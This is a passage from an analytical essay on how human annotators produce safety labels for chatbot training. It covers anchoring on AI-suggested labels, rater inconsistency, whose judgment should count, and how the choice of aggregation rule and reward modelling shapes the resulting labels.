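In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers, so they could tell when people accepted a mistake. Their 2,784 participants checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing saved them work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although in the general meta-analysis incentives tended to weaken anchoring.

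Judging harm is much more subjective than reading a table, but extra work could easily have the same effect in safety annotation. In PKU-SafeRLHF, an annotator who called an answer unsafe also had to mark the harm categories and choose a severity level, so "safe" was the quicker answer. If "safe" were also the suggested label, a tired annotator would be inclined to keep it both because it was suggested and because changing it meant more work.

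Suggestions also make agreement between annotators misleading. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers often use agreement to show that pre-filled labels are good, although annotators who follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong. Adding more annotators doesn't help if they all copy the same error. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier annotation studies in which the order of items and the layout of the screen affected people's work, so a form can influence annotators even without suggestions.

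### Answers without a settled opinion

A suggestion can more easily influence people who have no firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotators have settled opinions on value-laden items. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found that the answers on several issues were close to random. Many people apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway.

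Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers. Each row shows one annotator's ratings of the same answer on different occasions.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example ratings out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
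| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections are bad people: 63, 85 | Use it for training and respect disagreement |

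The team found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator gave the same prompt and answer, from the same model, ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These numbers don't show how common each type is, because the team looked only at inconsistent ratings. The classification is also partly circular, because a main test for a non-attitude was whether the researchers could imagine anybody having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes. The team also does not seem to have matched the earlier conversation, which may have affected some ratings. For example, a standard "you're welcome" could deserve 100 after good advice and 50 after bad advice.

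The four cases that involved contested values are the most relevant to safety labels. The team classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an annotator who wavers over a harmful answer is more likely to be torn between considerations than to have no view.

### Seven pairs of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording on the PluriHarms ratings, which run from 0 to 100. Software found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, which gave 673 cases where the same person had rated both prompts in a pair. The researchers judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. They counted two ratings as strongly inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points.

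| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating of each version | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Over the three pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons were strongly inconsistent. One annotator gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

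In the other four pairs, the researchers thought that one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the annotator rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version in which they injure it over several days. (The paper defines "consistent" for these four pairs in two incompatible ways, so its other percentages for them are hard to interpret.)

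Seven pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse in the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Some of these decisions are debatable. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about which degrees are common among executives, while the other is about where the current chief executive studied. Both are harmless, but the questions differ. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so an annotator without technical knowledge could reasonably find the first more worrying.

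A more serious problem is that no annotator in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute any difference within an equivalent pair to the wording, but the same person might have rated the same text very differently a second time. The averages suggest that this happened. For the security prompts, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, yet the average moved by only 1.1. Their changes must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, as random variation would. Ratings shifted clearly in one direction only for the reactor prompts.

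The team's follow-up survey doesn't resolve this. It had 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts, and only one pair showed a significant effect. Its figures are also hard to reconcile, since the average shift was 17.7 points but only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### What "inconsistent" meant in the 18.6% result

The finding that 18.6% of majority harm labels flipped without the most inconsistent annotators rests on neither repeated nor reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and then calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

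inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance for the same number of randomly chosen prompts

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. A low ratio means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

The ratio is a strange test of consistency, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious requests. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm between 80 and 90, while another rates a question about warning signs 10 and a request for methods 95. The second annotator will tend to have the higher ratio, but may have read the prompts more carefully.

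The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. Another explanation is that some people condemn whole subjects, and so give higher ratings, while others judge each request on its details. If so, removing the "inconsistent" annotators would remove the people who distinguish more carefully between requests.

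The 18.6% also looks too high. To measure the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed 11. The headline figure seems to come from adding these to get 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but removing the high-ratio half alone changed 17, or 11.3%. Some labels would also change if the annotators were split at random, especially since many prompts were borderline, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

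The broader argument holds despite these objections. An annotator who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 is not expressing a stable preference, and no method of combining labels can recover one. But the paper doesn't establish how many harm labels are this unstable.

### Checks for a stable view

The simplest check is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. Each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 bill.

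Rewording an item without changing its substance tests whether the label depends on the phrasing. "Hack a computer" and "gain unauthorized access to a computer system" are equivalent enough to compare, but "accurate" and "accurate and complete" are not, because the second adds a requirement. Several people should judge whether the versions match in meaning before any annotator sees them.

A developer needs both checks, because reworded items alone can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary wavering. Suppose that each rating includes random variation with variance σ², and that rewording shifts it by d points. The average squared difference between two ratings is then:

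same wording: 2σ²

different wording: 2σ² + d²

Subtracting the mean squared difference for repeated items from that for reworded items leaves d², the square of the shift due to wording. If the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 12 points for repeated items and 20 points for reworded ones, d² is 400 − 144 = 256, so the wording accounts for a shift of about 16 points. Without the repeated items, a developer would have attributed all 20 points to the wording.

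Randomizing the order of items keeps an item's ratings from always being skewed by the same earlier items, though earlier items can still affect each label. It also lets a developer compare an item's ratings when it follows something mild with its ratings when it follows something terrible. For pairwise choices, a developer can swap the two answers and see whether people keep choosing the one on the left.

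AI-suggested labels need a control group, as in the anchoring experiments. The developer can withhold the suggestion for a random share of items and compare the labels annotators give with and without it. Including a few deliberately wrong suggestions would also show how often annotators accept an incorrect label.

None of these checks shows whether annotators understood the question in the same way. Someone who takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" may give the same answer whatever the wording or order, and so look like an ideal annotator. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpreted the criteria and reached their answers.

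## Whose judgment has the best claim to count?

Annotators can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful even when each of them understands the question and would give the same answer next week. Whose label the developer should then keep depends partly on what kind of thing a judgment of harm is.

### Evidence of a harm, or part of what makes it one

On the evidential view, an annotator's judgment is evidence about a fact, like a witness's estimate of a car's speed. For example, whether a recipe for poison works doesn't depend on what annotators think. This view implies that safety preference data should encode the judgments of whoever is most often right.

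The public could still have the best claim because of its size. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each has a 60% chance, the majority of a five-person panel is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority of the larger panel is wrong about 98% of the time. A large panel can still reach the right answer when a minority of its members make scattered mistakes, but not when most of them make the same mistake.

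On the constitutive view, a community's judgment partly determines what counts as harm in that community. Whether a joke about a dead celebrity is cruel, for example, depends a good deal on what people there take such jokes to mean. Accuracy is a poor test in such cases because little about the harm is independent of the community's judgment. Safety preference data should therefore encode the judgment of the whole community. If a panel leaves some people out, its data encode the judgment of a smaller community instead.

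A community's judgment can only partly determine what counts as harm. If it determined this entirely, a majority that saw no harm in humiliating a minority could never be mistaken, and hardly anyone believes that.

### A cross-section of the public

American courts require juries to come from the whole community, largely for reasons other than accuracy. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. Louisiana summoned women only if they had volunteered in writing, so women made up at most a tenth of the jury list in Billy Taylor's district, though they were about half of the people eligible. The Court let Taylor object even though he was a man, and it didn't require him to show that women would have judged his case better, or even differently.

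The fair-cross-section requirement applies to the jury pool, so the jurors who hear a case need not mirror the community. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the Court asked whether a distinctive group's share of the pool was unreasonably low and whether the selection system kept it low. A developer could apply the same test when recruiting raters. A panel of five can't mirror a country's population, but the developer can check whether a language test, a degree requirement or the rate of pay keeps some people off every panel.

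The case for the public's judgment is clearest in damages for pain. American judges tell juries to award a "fair and reasonable" sum but give them no formula, and losses such as being unable to hug a child have no market price. Hans argues in *What's It Worth?* (2014) that the jury's figure expresses what the community thinks the injury is worth.

Hans was answering the legal scholar Jason Solomon, who thinks that community values seldom affect damages because punitive awards are rare and pain and suffering is the only other open-ended category. George Priest had made a similar argument using records from Cook County, Illinois, where civil juries between 1959 and 1979 spent over half their time on routine damages such as sprains and whiplash. Hans replies that even a whiplash award decides how much the person who caused an injury should pay the person who suffered it. That is true, but it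 doesn't show that different communities or juries would apply different values to whiplash. Many safety labels probably involve similarly routine judgments, which almost any panel could make.

### The outrage heuristic

A panel that perfectly represents the public can still share all of the public's mistakes. Sunstein calls the mental shortcut behind the Texas ratings the "outrage heuristic," in which people punish according to how outraged they feel.

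Economists who want penalties to deter would take account of how often wrongdoers get away with it. If each injury costs H and the company has to pay for only a fraction p of the injuries it causes, it bears the full cost of its conduct only if

total damages = H / p

For an injury that costs $200,000 and a company that pays half the time, the total is $400,000, half of it compensation and half punitive damages. (Sunstein's own example sets the punitive part at twice the compensation, which would make the company pay one and a half times the harm it does.)

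Ordinary people don't base penalties on how likely wrongdoing is to be detected. In one experiment, Sunstein and his colleagues varied the chance of detection for the same wrongdoing, and the damages people awarded didn't change. In another, most people disapproved when officials raised or lowered penalties because of that chance.

An annotator who goes by outrage would probably rate a filthy joke as worse than a polite answer that gets a drug dose wrong.

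Retributivists, who think that punishment should match what a wrongdoer deserves, would deny that Sunstein's participants made a mistake. Immanuel Kant held that a court must never punish someone merely to promote some other good. On their view, a company that hid a faulty safety cap deserves the same penalty whether regulators catch half of such companies or a tenth of them. Sunstein leaves room for this reply by describing the participants' judgments as errors "from the utilitarian point of view".

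The reply is a good one for punishment, though it doesn't excuse inconsistency, such as the reversal when people saw the business fraud and the injured child together. It doesn't carry over well to safety labels, because a label doesn't punish anyone. The developer uses it to decide what a model will write in future. That decision isn't about what anyone deserves, so the chance that an answer will hurt someone has to count. An answer that wrongs its reader directly, such as a degrading insult, is an exception, because outrage at it may be a response to the harm itself.

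### Trained experts

If lay people err in a predictable direction, training seems the natural remedy, and there is good evidence that it can help. Kahan and five co-authors gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One concerned the officer who alerted a family-counselling centre. The other concerned a law against leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who would cross illegally, and half that they were builders working on a border fence, though the defendants' identity has no bearing on whether the containers were junk.

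Who had left the water mattered a great deal to the public. Among people with hierarchical and individualist views, 77% found a violation when aid workers had left it, but only 41% did when builders had. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian views, the figures were 52% and 74%. Across both problems, members of the public were about 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview. For judges, the estimate was −5 points with a margin of error of 12, so they showed no sign of the effect. Lawyers resembled the judges, while law students were only somewhat less biased than the public.

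When Kahan's team asked the judges about the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, they divided along the same cultural lines as other people. Their training seems to have prevented this split only while they did legal reasoning. The nearest equivalent in annotation is prescriptive labelling by people with long practice in applying a policy, and they too might split along cultural lines when asked for their own opinions. The study also tested only whether judges' verdicts followed their worldviews, but judges can disagree for other reasons or agree on a wrong verdict.

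Psychiatrists also train for years, but no statute defines a good chatbot reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models wrote to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including how severe any harm could be, how likely it was, and whether the model made its own limits clear.

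The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement. The results ranged from 0.087 for making limits clear to 0.295 for active listening, with 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood.

Interviews afterwards suggested why. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B cared about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Expert C wanted attention to the user's culture, and gave high marks for clear limits only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clear limits,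 including 163 of the 170 that Expert A had given a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold incompatible clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. But each philosophy is represented by only one psychiatrist, so it is hard to tell whether the differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could also come from inconsistency in each expert's own ratings, though that can't explain 332 identical scores.

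The low correlations also make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. An intraclass correlation falls when the items are much alike, even if the raters' scores are close. Expert C's averages for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which left little room for replies to differ. Across all factors, a typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three. (The paper is also unclear about what those high scores mean. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as a sign that Expert C saw more danger.)

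According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. But in the full results, replies that might reinforce hallucinations have a slightly higher average deviation (0.602) than replies about suicide (0.598). The lowest average, for replies about ADHD, is 0.461, only about 0.14 below the highest.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible position. That may be true if the aim is to find out which expert is right. But judges apply statutes they think are foolish, and a psychiatrist could likewise apply a rule they disagree with on whether a model must say that it is an AI, though someone else would have to write the rule.

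On the evidential view, experts must also show that they are accurate, and their accuracy varies by subject. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. A chemist's judgment about whether a recipe will produce a toxic gas has a much stronger claim to count, because somebody can test it.

### The people who would bear the harm

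Patients, unlike psychiatrists, have to live with the reply. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers also have their own knowledge of what helps. Someone who has had an eating disorder may see at once why a cheerful meal plan is dangerous. Members of an ethnic group can often tell a slur used fondly between friends from the same word used to wound, which outsiders easily get wrong. Apart from what they know, people who will be harmed by a mistake have a claim to a say in whether to risk it.

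Affected people aren't all harmed by the same mistake. A chatbot that too readily ends conversations and refers people to a professional may fail someone who can't afford one, but doing so too rarely may fail someone in acute crisis. Some members of a group use a slur among themselves, while others can't bear to hear it from anyone. A developer who recruits "affected people" has to choose which ones, and that choice can determine the label in advance.

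Courts let lawyers challenge jurors with a personal stake, but a challenge could remove a well-informed juror as easily as a biased one. Survivors of sexual abuse, for example, have been found more likely to believe child victims. They may understand how abused children behave, or they may be too quick to believe, and we can't tell which from their verdicts alone. If a safety label is treated as evidence of harm, the developer should test whether affected people spot dangers that others miss. If the label partly determines what counts as harm, their stake is a reason to include them, though not to let them decide alone.

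### The developer with a written policy

Whichever labels it uses, a developer still has to turn conflicting advice into one model. The best argument for letting the developer's own policy govern is that people can read it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, as a public reference that outsiders can criticise and help improve. Nobody can do that with the private instincts of 40 contractors. Detailed rules also make labels more consistent, as they did for the hate speech annotators who had full guidelines.

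Published rules change, however. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of them harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Labels that annotators gave under an older version may not fit the new one.

The more serious objection is that nobody chose the developer to decide. In January 2026 Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its model, Claude. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) asks what is lost when such a document doesn't name human rights explicitly, and what that could mean in surveillance or war. A critique in *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* calls the constitution impressive but the work of one small group, and regrets that Anthropic didn't consult citizens' assemblies or the wider public about a model that will exercise power over people.

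For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might reasonably differ, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements with the model were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

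The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, which could have brought its rankings closer to people's regardless of the Spec's content.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt participants' preferences on politically tailored content and erotica. Its internal review had weighed risks that no participant could see in a single answer, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI treated the public's views as advice and decided which to adopt, without asking participants whether its proposed changes matched what they meant.

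*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave the public a larger role. Researchers collected rules from a representative sample of US adults, then trained one model on those rules and another on Anthropic's standard rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. So public rules need not make a model less capable, though these tests don't measure whether the public would accept the result.

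A citizens' assembly would add discussion, which may not moderate people's views. Sunstein describes a study in which about 3,000 people first judged cases alone and then agreed on verdicts in groups of six. Groups whose members leaned towards severe punishment usually reached a harsher verdict than their median member had, and groups that leaned towards leniency usually reached a milder one. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much money as the highest amount any member had chosen alone. Assemblies usually hear from specialists and have trained facilitators, so they might do better, but a developer should collect members' private judgments first and compare them with the assembly's.

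### A question about self-harm

One PluriHarms prompt is about the objects that the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Suppose a user adds that the request is for a literature review, and the chatbot replies with an accurate list and a crisis line number but no instructions.

Many members of the public would probably recoil from the subject. Someone who used to self-harm might find the list a dangerous reminder, while the father of a teenager who self-harms might want it so he can clear the bathroom cabinet. Of the three psychiatrists, Expert A might pass the reply, Expert B might find it cold, and Expert C might mark it down because it didn't identify the model as an AI. Of all these people, only the developer can see that many people will send this question and that some of them will not be researchers.

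A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. Let q be the share of askers who are at risk, h the average harm that the list does to each of them, and b its average benefit to everyone else. The reply does more harm than good if

q × h > (1 − q) × b

If 1% of askers are at risk, the average harm to each of them would have to be more than 99 times the average benefit to each of the others for the total harm to outweigh the total benefit. The share at risk and the list's effect on them are questions of fact. Usage data and research on self-harm can help answer both, and an annotator's guess is only as good as the knowledge behind it. But it is a value judgment how many saved afternoons in the library would justify one person's relapse. A psychiatrist has no special authority to make that judgment, and a cross-section of the public that includes people who have self-harmed has a better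 claim to make it.

Asking about likelihood and severity separately would therefore help here too, because the developer could put each question to the people best able to answer it.

The public may also notice more than the outrage heuristic suggests. In one conversation from OpenAI's exercise, a researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company's automated method for proposing rule changes had not identified this preference.

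### Different judges for different harms

The answer should therefore depend on the kind of harm. Security experts should judge whether code will damage a power station, because they can check the answer. The group targeted by a demeaning stereotype should have a strong say, since much of the harm lies in what the image means to them. A cross-section of the public has the best claim to judge graphic but lawful content, which is closer to the jury's award for pain. Someone judging a single answer can't see harms that appear only at scale, such as those from thousands of political messages each tailored to one voter. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not simply following its participants on that point, but a company with a commercial interest shouldn't be the only one to weigh such risks.

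This division is weak because somebody has to sort the items first, and many fit more than one category. The self-harm question, for example, is medical, moral and statistical. Sorting can also make a contested choice look administrative. If a developer files slurs under "profanity", it may never ask the people the slurs target. The categories, and the kind of judge assigned to each, therefore belong in the published policy, where outsiders can object to them.

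## How should conflicting labels be combined into one?

Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a regional accent, and 100 annotators judge whether it is harmful. The dataset has room for only one label. Eighty of the annotators grew up outside the region (group A) and 20 grew up in it (group B). Twenty people in group A and 15 in group B call the joke harmful.

| Rule | Share who call the joke harmful | Label |
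|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35 of 100, or 35% | Safe |
| Group B alone | 15 of 20, or 75% | Harmful |
| Equal weight for each group | (25% + 75%) / 2 = 50% | Tie |
| Harmful if at least 30% say so | 35 of 100, or 35% | Harmful |

A developer who picks the rule after seeing the votes can get almost any label it likes, so it should fix the rule beforehand.

The first three rows differ only in how much group B counts. If w is the weight on group B, then

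score = (1 − w) × 25% + w × 75% = 25% + 50% × w

If every person counts equally, group B's weight w is its share of the panel, 0.2, and the joke scores 35%. The joke is labeled harmful if w is above 0.5 when the threshold is 50%, or above 0.1 when the threshold is 30%.

### The luck of a small panel

Hardly any project pays 100 people to judge one joke. Suppose it draws five at random from a large population that divides in the same way. The chance that at least three of them call the joke harmful is

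10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² + 5 × 0.35⁴ × 0.65 + 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.24

So about one panel in four would label the joke harmful, although 65% of the population thinks it is safe. The label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A third of the panels would have nobody from the region, and only 10% of those would label the joke harmful, compared with 38% of panels with two people from the region.

A 30% threshold is even less stable with five people. It requires two votes, since one is only 20%, and 57% of panels would meet it while 43% would not.

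*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* roughly estimates how many labels might depend on this kind of luck. In the study, several AI models labelled items from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of them. From this, the paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. The estimate extrapolates from AI models to humans, and it is based on single annotators, whose labels change more easily than a panel's majority label.

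### What each rule takes for granted

A developer who uses majority vote treats the 35 dissenters as either mistaken or outvoted. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, accept that averaging works well when the truth is clear, because the few who disagree with a nearly unanimous label were probably not paying attention. Inattention is a poor explanation for the disagreement over the joke, though, since it would have to affect three quarters of one group and a quarter of the other. The remaining defence of majority vote is that everyone's view should count the same, which is a respectable principle but doesn't account for how badly the joke hurts anyone.

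Using group B alone makes sense if people from the region understand the joke better or are the people it hurts. Fleisig and colleagues make both arguments for groups that a text may demean. They also cite earlier work in which combined labels matched White annotators' opinions better than Black annotators', because panels usually included few Black annotators. But this rule discards 80 votes and relies on 20 people, five of whom disagree with the result.

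Giving more weight to the targeted group's labels can make the data stricter for some groups and more permissive for others. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a post was about with ratings from outsiders. Members gave higher ratings than outsiders to posts about Asian people, but lower ones to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

If each group gets equal weight, one person from the region counts as much as four people from elsewhere. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a joke is acceptable to both communities, not just to most individuals. The weakness is that someone has to define the groups. If the developer splits group A into northerners and southerners who vote alike, and gives all three groups equal weight, the score falls from 50% to about 42% and the joke counts as safe, even though nobody has changed their mind.

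A threshold can reflect the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful item and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

A 30% threshold is right if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For instructions that could kill someone, the threshold should be much lower. But the calculation makes a big assumption by treating the share of votes as a probability of harm. If the joke really hurts 35% of people and amuses the rest, setting the threshold means deciding what share of people a joke may hurt before the model should stop telling it.

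Severity ratings also require a choice between a mean and a median. Suppose the 35 annotators who object to the joke rate it 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the other 65 rate it 2. The median is 2, but the mean is 3.4, which is above the midpoint. A mean lets strong feelings count, which is good if those 35 people are badly hurt and bad if they give everything a 6. One person can also move a mean more easily. In a panel of five, an annotator who switches from 2 to 6 raises the mean by 0.8 and often leaves the median where it was. This was a strong reason to prefer medians on the dollar scale, where a few people name enormous sums, but it matters less on a scale that stops at 6.

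### When a majority is likely to be right

The formula that gave 24% for the small panel is also the one behind Condorcet's result about majorities, known as the jury theorem. If each of n annotators has a probability p of being right, and n is odd, then

P(majority is right) = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The theorem requires independent judgments, annotators who are right more often than wrong, and a question that has a right answer.

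The accent joke may not have a right answer. But suppose the same 100 people had cast the same votes on a chatbot's tip for mixing two cleaning products, and the 20 people in group B were chemists. Whether the mixture gives off a toxic gas is a factual question with a right answer. There is often a right label for dangerous advice, but often not for insults or graphic images. In prescriptive labelling, a clear enough rule can supply a right answer to questions that otherwise have none.

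If the mixture is toxic, only 35% of the annotators were right. A majority of five would then be right 24% of the time, and a majority of 101 about once in a thousand. If the mixture is harmless, 65% were right, and the larger panel would almost never be wrong. We can't tell which is the case from the votes alone. Even annotators who are right about most items may be wrong about most items of one kind, such as subtle chemical dangers or slang they have never heard. In DICES, the lay majority passed many conversations that the safety experts called unsafe. If the experts were right, a bigger lay panel would have made the same mistakes with more confidence.

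Independence is the easiest condition to overestimate. Annotators usually work alone, but they may share a guideline, a country and an AI-suggested label. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, then n annotators are only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, a hundred annotators are worth fewer than five. No panel, however large, would be worth more than five, because the formula can't exceed 1/ρ.

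A developer that knew how often each group was right could do better than a simple majority. By Bayes' rule, each independent vote should have a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. Suppose the chemists are right 75% of the time and everyone else 55%. A chemist's vote then has a weight of 1.10, and anyone else's 0.20. The chemists have ten more votes for "harmful" than for "safe", with a total weight of 11.0. The others have 40 more for "safe", with a total weight of 8.0, so the weighted vote labels the tip harmful.

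If the others are right 60% of the time instead of 55%, their 40 votes are worth 16.2 and the tip is labeled safe. The label changes at about 57%. A developer would need many test items with known answers to estimate accuracy that closely, and shared errors would make the sums misleading anyway. Still, greater accuracy is a sound reason to give chemists extra weight, regardless of whom the gas would hurt. People from the region may also deserve extra weight on the accent joke, but mostly because of their stake in it, so an accuracy test can't determine how much.

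### One reward gap for two very different publics

Some developers never take a vote. They pool every annotator's pairwise choice and fit the Bradley–Terry formula to all of them. Suppose the chatbot could also tell a bland joke about the weather. The 65 annotators who consider the accent joke safe choose it over the bland one, and the other 35 choose the bland one. If d is the accent joke's reward minus the bland joke's, training maximises

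65 × ln sigmoid(d) + 35 × ln(1 − sigmoid(d))

The maximum is where sigmoid(d) = 0.65, so d = ln(65/35), or about 0.62.

A population without camps can produce the same result. If everybody slightly prefers the accent joke and picks it 65% of the time, depending on their mood, a hundred choices will again split about 65 to 35, and the reward gap will again be about 0.62. But in the first population, 35 people lose out every time the model tells the accent joke, whereas in the second, nobody minds much either way. As Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden Consensus*, standard reward modelling often assumes that pooled choices are noisy observations of one shared preference.

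Fitting the groups separately would reveal the difference, since the gap is +1.10 for group A and −1.10 for group B. Asking people twice would also help, because members of firm camps would repeat their choice every time, while mildly inclined people would do so only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A pooled fit doesn't use either kind of information, even if the dataset contains it.

Taking a majority vote before the fit loses even more information than pooling individual choices, because it discards how close the vote was. If the only record is that the accent joke won, a larger gap d always makes that record more probable, so no finite gap fits best. In practice, other data and the limits on training keep the gap finite.

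The next stage of training can then turn a small lead into a near-certainty. A common method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to tell either joke, a β of 1 produces the accent joke 65% of the time. A β of 0.1 produces it 99.8% of the time. The people who preferred the weather joke were 35% of the panel, and they would almost never hear it.

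### Answers that come second

Choosing a single winner also hides whether people found the other answers acceptable. Chua and colleagues studied this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on local subjects. Three participants judged three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For instance, a system that keeps only one answer to when Malaysia became independent drops either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed.

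On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers "hidden consensus". But chance could produce a similar figure. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if every acceptance had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers. Several answers were unanimously accepted on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly more than the roughly 18% expected by chance. However, the participants' written reasons show that some of the losing answers had thoughtful support. For example, one participant group's second choice, on solidarity with Gaza at work, won approval for weighing moral principle against a person's career.

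The paper also reports that picking a winner for each prompt made answer A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36, although B had more acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking method could account for much of A's lead.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a trained one would give a close runner-up a score close to the winner's instead of discarding it. Their practical point still holds, because an annotator who has to choose one answer can't report that both are fine. Giving each answer its own safety label, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, keeps that information.

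### Models trained on differently combined labels

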